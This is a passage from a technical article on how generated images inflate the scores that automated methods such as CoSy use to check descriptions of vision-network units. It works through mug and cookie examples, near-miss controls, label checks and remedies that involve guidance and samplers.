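None of this involves superstimuli. The strongest response would average about 3.5 among 50 guided mugs and about 7.2 among 1,000 controls.

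The unit isn't selective for mugs either, since 19% of the controls produce a stronger response than the average photographed mug. Guidance doesn't change the responses to the controls, so the rise in AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 is not new evidence of selectivity.

### Round things that pass as cookies

Real pictures have many attributes, and a prototypical image tends to show all the usual ones. Rassin and colleagues found that 98% of the cookies they counted were round, which makes cookies a good example for working out how this affects scores.

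Assume that 80% of photographed cookies are round and that 10% of random control photographs show something round. Both figures are invented for the example. The unit's response is about 1 to anything round and about 0 to everything else, with slight random variation that breaks ties. If a share $r$ of the concept images and a share $c$ of the controls are round, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{r-c}{2}$$

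The roundness unit has an AUC of 0.85 for "cookie" with photographs and 0.94 with generated images. The table also includes a unit that responds to all cookies and one that responds only to round cookies. Its figures do not account for the few cookies that random controls would contain.

| Concept images | Control images | Unit for round things | Unit for cookies | Unit for round cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
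| Photographed cookies | random | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Generated cookies | random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Generated cookies | round objects, no cookies | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Square cookies | random | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With generated cookies and random controls, all three units look like cookie units. Random controls can't reveal the error because only 10% of them are round. The unit that responds to round objects responds to all of these, but that lowers its AUC by only 0.05, half their share. Using 10,000 random controls instead of 100 would estimate the same misleading score more precisely.

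Near-miss images distinguish the three units. Round objects that aren't cookies, such as coins, clocks and plates, reduce the roundness unit's performance to chance. Square cookies do the same and, unlike the round objects, also identify the unit that responds only to round cookies. Claims of selectivity need to be tested with near misses like the round objects, and claims of sufficiency with near misses like the square cookies.

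The tester has to choose near misses to test a particular rival explanation. Cookies are also brown and often lie on plates, and square cookies on a plate would not expose a unit that responds to plates. If the generator made half of the "square" cookies round, the roundness unit's AUC in the last row would be 0.70 instead of 0.45, and the tester might accept the description. Someone has to look at the pictures, or have a model sort them, before trusting the result.

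### Too narrow and too broad

The label "cookie" is too narrow for the roundness unit and too broad for the unit that responds only to round cookies. The two label checks by Oikarinen and colleagues correspond to these errors. One deletes half of a concept's labels, the other adds as many random labels as there were correct ones, and a reliable score should fall in both cases.

The table shows the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, with each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each percentage is an average over eight combinations of network and data.

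| Score | Concept too narrow | Concept too broad |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 53% | 100% |
| MAD, without division by the standard deviation | 60% | 99% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% |

(What Oikarinen and colleagues call plain AUC treats the concept as a predictor of the unit's activity. CoSy's version, which they list as "inverse AUC", treats the unit as a detector of the concept.)

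AUC and MAD thus fall when a concept is too broad, but often don't when it is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to rare concepts. Deleting half of a concept's labels moves those images into the control group, where they should lower the score. For a perfect unit, the AUC falls by 0.026 if the concept appears in 10% of images, but by only 0.0003 if it appears in one in a thousand, as a single ImageNet class does. Similarly, the roundness unit went undetected because the controls contained too few of the other things it responds to.

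Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the check with real subclasses from WordNet, because randomly deleting labels may not resemble real mistakes, such as describing a dog unit as a pug unit. They used output units for broader categories built from ImageNet's classes. CoSy's version of AUC fell for 54% of these units and MAD for 52%, almost the same as with random deletions.

AUC and MAD have a particular advantage in tests with generated images, because incomplete labels barely affect them. Such a test labels an image as showing the concept only if the generator made it from the concept's prompt, but some of the control photographs may show the concept too. The drawback is that a description that is too narrow barely affects the scores either.

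Generated images can also remove the protection against overly broad descriptions, which normally score lower because some images of the concept leave the unit inactive. In the cookie example, the unit for round cookies loses 0.10 of AUC with photographs, because a fifth of the cookies aren't round, but only 0.01 with generated cookies. The label checks can't reveal this problem because they change the labels and keep the images. A score that passes both checks on labelled photographs can still miss an overly broad description if the generated images include no square cookies.

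### When the ranking survives

Inflation does less harm if the tester only wants to know which description is better. If the generator raises the average response by the same amount for every description of a unit, all the scores are too high, but their order by MAD stays the same. No plausible exaggeration would reverse a gap as large as the one in the CoSy check on classifier outputs, where correct labels beat random ones by 6 to 13 control standard deviations.

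The ranking of descriptions is less reliable when one is much easier to draw than another. Suppose the tester compares "cookie" with the correct description, "round object", for the roundness unit. Photographs of round objects all activate the unit, so the correct description gets an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for "cookie". If a generator given the vague phrase "round object" draws something clearly round in only 85% of its pictures, the correct description falls to 0.88 and "cookie" rises to 0.94. The wrong description would score higher whenever the generator failed on more than 2% of the pictures for the correct one.

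Kopf and colleagues discuss a similar pair, pointing out that "a round object" may tell a user more than "a tennis ball" if the network will be used on several kinds of images. They argue that when a generator illustrates an abstract phrase such as "white objects" poorly, this partly reflects the quality of the description, since people should be able to understand it. This defence is weak for simple visual properties, because anyone can understand "white objects" and pick out photographs that fit.

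Comparisons between two concrete nouns are safer but can still mislead. AUC has an extra weakness here, because it rises when the images of one description are more alike. Suppose photographs for description A have a mean response of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and images for description B have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.49. With the controls from the mug example, B scores slightly higher on AUC (0.809 to 0.804), but A scores higher on MAD (0.94 to 0.89).

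The two scores disagree in practice. For three of the six networks in Kopf and colleagues' comparison of methods, INVERT has the higher average AUC and CLIP-Dissect has the higher average MAD. They note that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose labels. Differences in how alike the images are could also contribute, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two causes.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining a test on generated images with a second test on existing photographs. The first measures precision. In the second, people or a model estimate recall from the photographs that activate the unit. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high.

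This corrects the ranking in the cookie example. "Cookie" has a precision of 98%, but if one photograph in a thousand shows a cookie, only 0.8% of the round things that activate the unit are cookies, so its F1 is about 0.02. "Round object" has a precision of 85% because of the failed drawings, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.92. But the combination doesn't help with the unit for round cookies, because the generated images still leave out square cookies, which inflates precision. "Cookie" would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.99 with generated images, compared with 0.89 with photographs.

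### Lower guidance

Reducing the guidance scale is the simplest way to reduce exaggeration. When Kwon and colleagues lowered it to 2, the pictures covered more of the real images, and their FID improved in five of the six comparisons. However, the match between picture and prompt, measured with CLIP, got worse in all six.

The best scale depends on the measure. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found an optimum of 1.6 with FID, which uses Inception's features, and 2.4 with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. A scale that makes generated mugs natural as measured by one vision network's features may therefore leave them exaggerated as measured by another's, including those of the network under test.

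Weak guidance also produces more pictures that don't show the concept, and these lower the score for a reason unrelated to exaggeration. If a share $f$ of the images fail and produce the same responses as random controls, the measured AUC is

$$(1-f)\times\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{concept}}+f\times 0.5$$

and MAD shrinks by the factor $1 - f$. Return to the mug unit and suppose that guidance of 5 produces no failures, while weak guidance produces perfectly natural mugs in 80% of pictures and no mug in the rest. The AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.73. Half of this drop comes from removing the exaggeration, which brings the score to its true value of 0.79. The other half comes from the missing mugs and makes the description look worse than it is.

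If the failures are removed afterwards by keeping only the pictures that a classifier recognises with high confidence, the set would favour typical mugs again, much as it does with guidance. It is safer to ask a person or a vision-language model whether each picture contains a mug at all, since half-hidden and chipped mugs can then stay in the set.

### Guidance in a limited range

A tester can also keep guidance strong but apply it during only part of sampling. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, largely unnecessary at low ones and useful in the middle. Restricting guidance to the middle noise levels improved the best published FID for 512-pixel ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40. They also report benefits for Stable Diffusion XL, the generator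 CoSy uses.

Limiting guidance to the middle range of noise levels fits the mechanisms better than uniformly lowering its scale. Measurements by Backour and colleagues suggested that guidance exaggerates the class mainly at high noise and repairs the picture at lower noise, so this limit should remove much of the shift while keeping the objects well formed.

However, the evidence consists of FID and similar measures, and a better FID doesn't guarantee that a particular unit will respond to the generated images as it does to photographs. The early steps settle the layout, so leaving them unguided may also produce more images in which a prompted object is missing or tiny. The tester should count those images separately.

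### Samplers that seek variety

Several newer methods try to restore variety without lowering guidance. The table compares three remedies on ImageNet prompts, using results from Kwon and colleagues. CADS (2023) adds noise to the encoded prompt early in sampling. DAVE, Kwon and colleagues' own method, weakens the shared average inside the network. SANA 1.5 is another recent text-to-image model.

| Generator and sampling | Real images with a generated one nearby | Generated images with a real one nearby | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
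|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, default | 26% | 86% | 0.295 |
| with $g = 2$ | 51% | 81% | 0.286 |
| with CADS | 57% | 79% | 0.291 |
| with DAVE | 65% | 81% | 0.290 |
| SANA 1.5, default | 16% | 79% | 0.292 |
| with $g = 2$ | 28% | 80% | 0.283 |
| with CADS | 58% | 40% | 0.262 |
| with DAVE | 53% | 76% | 0.289 |

DAVE increases coverage more than low guidance does, and its images stay closer to the prompt. CADS does well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but on SANA more than half of its images are no longer close to any real image, and its FID rises from 28 to 68. The variety in such a set comes from broken images, which could themselves lower a unit's score, so a tester who changes the sampler has to check image quality for each generator.

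Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, choose the starting noises instead. Their method, DetNO, predicts from each noise roughly what the finished picture will look like. It then adjusts all the noises together to make the predictions fill as large a volume as possible, with a penalty for moving any prediction too far from its starting point. Considering the whole set matters because pictures can all differ from one another and still vary in only a few ways. For example, 20 cookies may all be different sizes but still all be round.

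Lee and colleagues report that their method produces more varied sets of three to five pictures than other methods do, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3. When they trained classifiers on a few real photographs per class plus generated pictures, the more varied pictures improved accuracy. This is evidence that the added variety at least partly resembles real variety. The small set size is relevant because LINE scores each phrase on only five pictures.

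A claim of sufficiency depends on what share of real mugs activate the unit, so the most varied set of pictures isn't necessarily the right test. A method that spreads its pictures as widely as possible may include too many rare mugs, and a unit that responds to 90% of real mugs could then respond to a much smaller share of the pictures.

Restoring variety also doesn't undo the shift. In the "shifted only" row of the first table, the sampler restores the natural spread, but every mug keeps its slightly exaggerated features. AUC falls only from 0.85 to 0.83, and MAD stays at 1.06. The share of mugs above the 95th percentile becomes 9.7%, about twice the share for photographs, so the description would look more sufficient than it is at both thresholds.

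### Prompts with chosen attributes

Varying the prompt gives the tester more control over which kinds of variety return to the images. Pooling six prompts raised the attribute scores that Rassin and colleagues measured, but those prompts changed only the setting and left the attributes to the generator. A tester can also name the attributes in the prompt, for example by generating round cookies and square ones separately.

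The results can then be weighted by how common each kind is in photographs. For the roundness unit, round cookies have an AUC of 0.95 against random controls and square ones have 0.45. With the assumed proportions of 80% and 20%,

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.45=0.85$$

which is the score that photographs would give. Reporting the two figures separately is even better, because the gap between them reveals that the unit depends on shape.

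This only works for attributes someone thinks of, and the weights have to come from real pictures. It also leaves each subset as exaggerated as before, so all the square cookies could still be brown, centred and well lit.

### Natural counterparts

Photographs of the same concept are the most direct check, and a small number can be enough. In the mug example, 55% of photographs and 85% of guided images pass the 80th-percentile threshold. With 50 of each, this 30-point difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is enough to detect reliably, but a 5-point difference would need far more photographs. Labelled collections are also somewhat biased, because annotators tend to keep pictures in which they can recognise the object.

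When a description has no labelled photographs, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model estimate how likely each existing image is to show the concept, so no images need to be generated. They tested this on the output units of a vision transformer by scoring every pairing of a unit and a description and measuring how well the score separated correct pairings from wrong ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and random guessing gets close to 0.

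| Score | True labels | Labels estimated by SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Every score is considerably less accurate with estimated labels, and CoSy's AUC loses the most accuracy. The best scores still separate right from wrong descriptions fairly well, so this is a reasonable second test for a description that generated images support. The two tests have different sources of error: SigLIP's mistakes about real photographs in this one, and the way the generator draws in the other. A description that passes both is therefore less likely to have passed because of either kind of error.

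A tester can also estimate the error for concepts without photographs by using concepts that have them. For a given unit or layer, the tester generates images of perhaps 50 labelled concepts and records how much each concept's score on these images differs from its score on photographs. The average difference estimates the general inflation, and the spread shows how much the inflation varies between concepts. If the MAD differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 for one new description over another means very little. The estimate is most reliable for descriptions similar to the concepts tested, so 50 everyday objects would give little idea of the error for "white areas".
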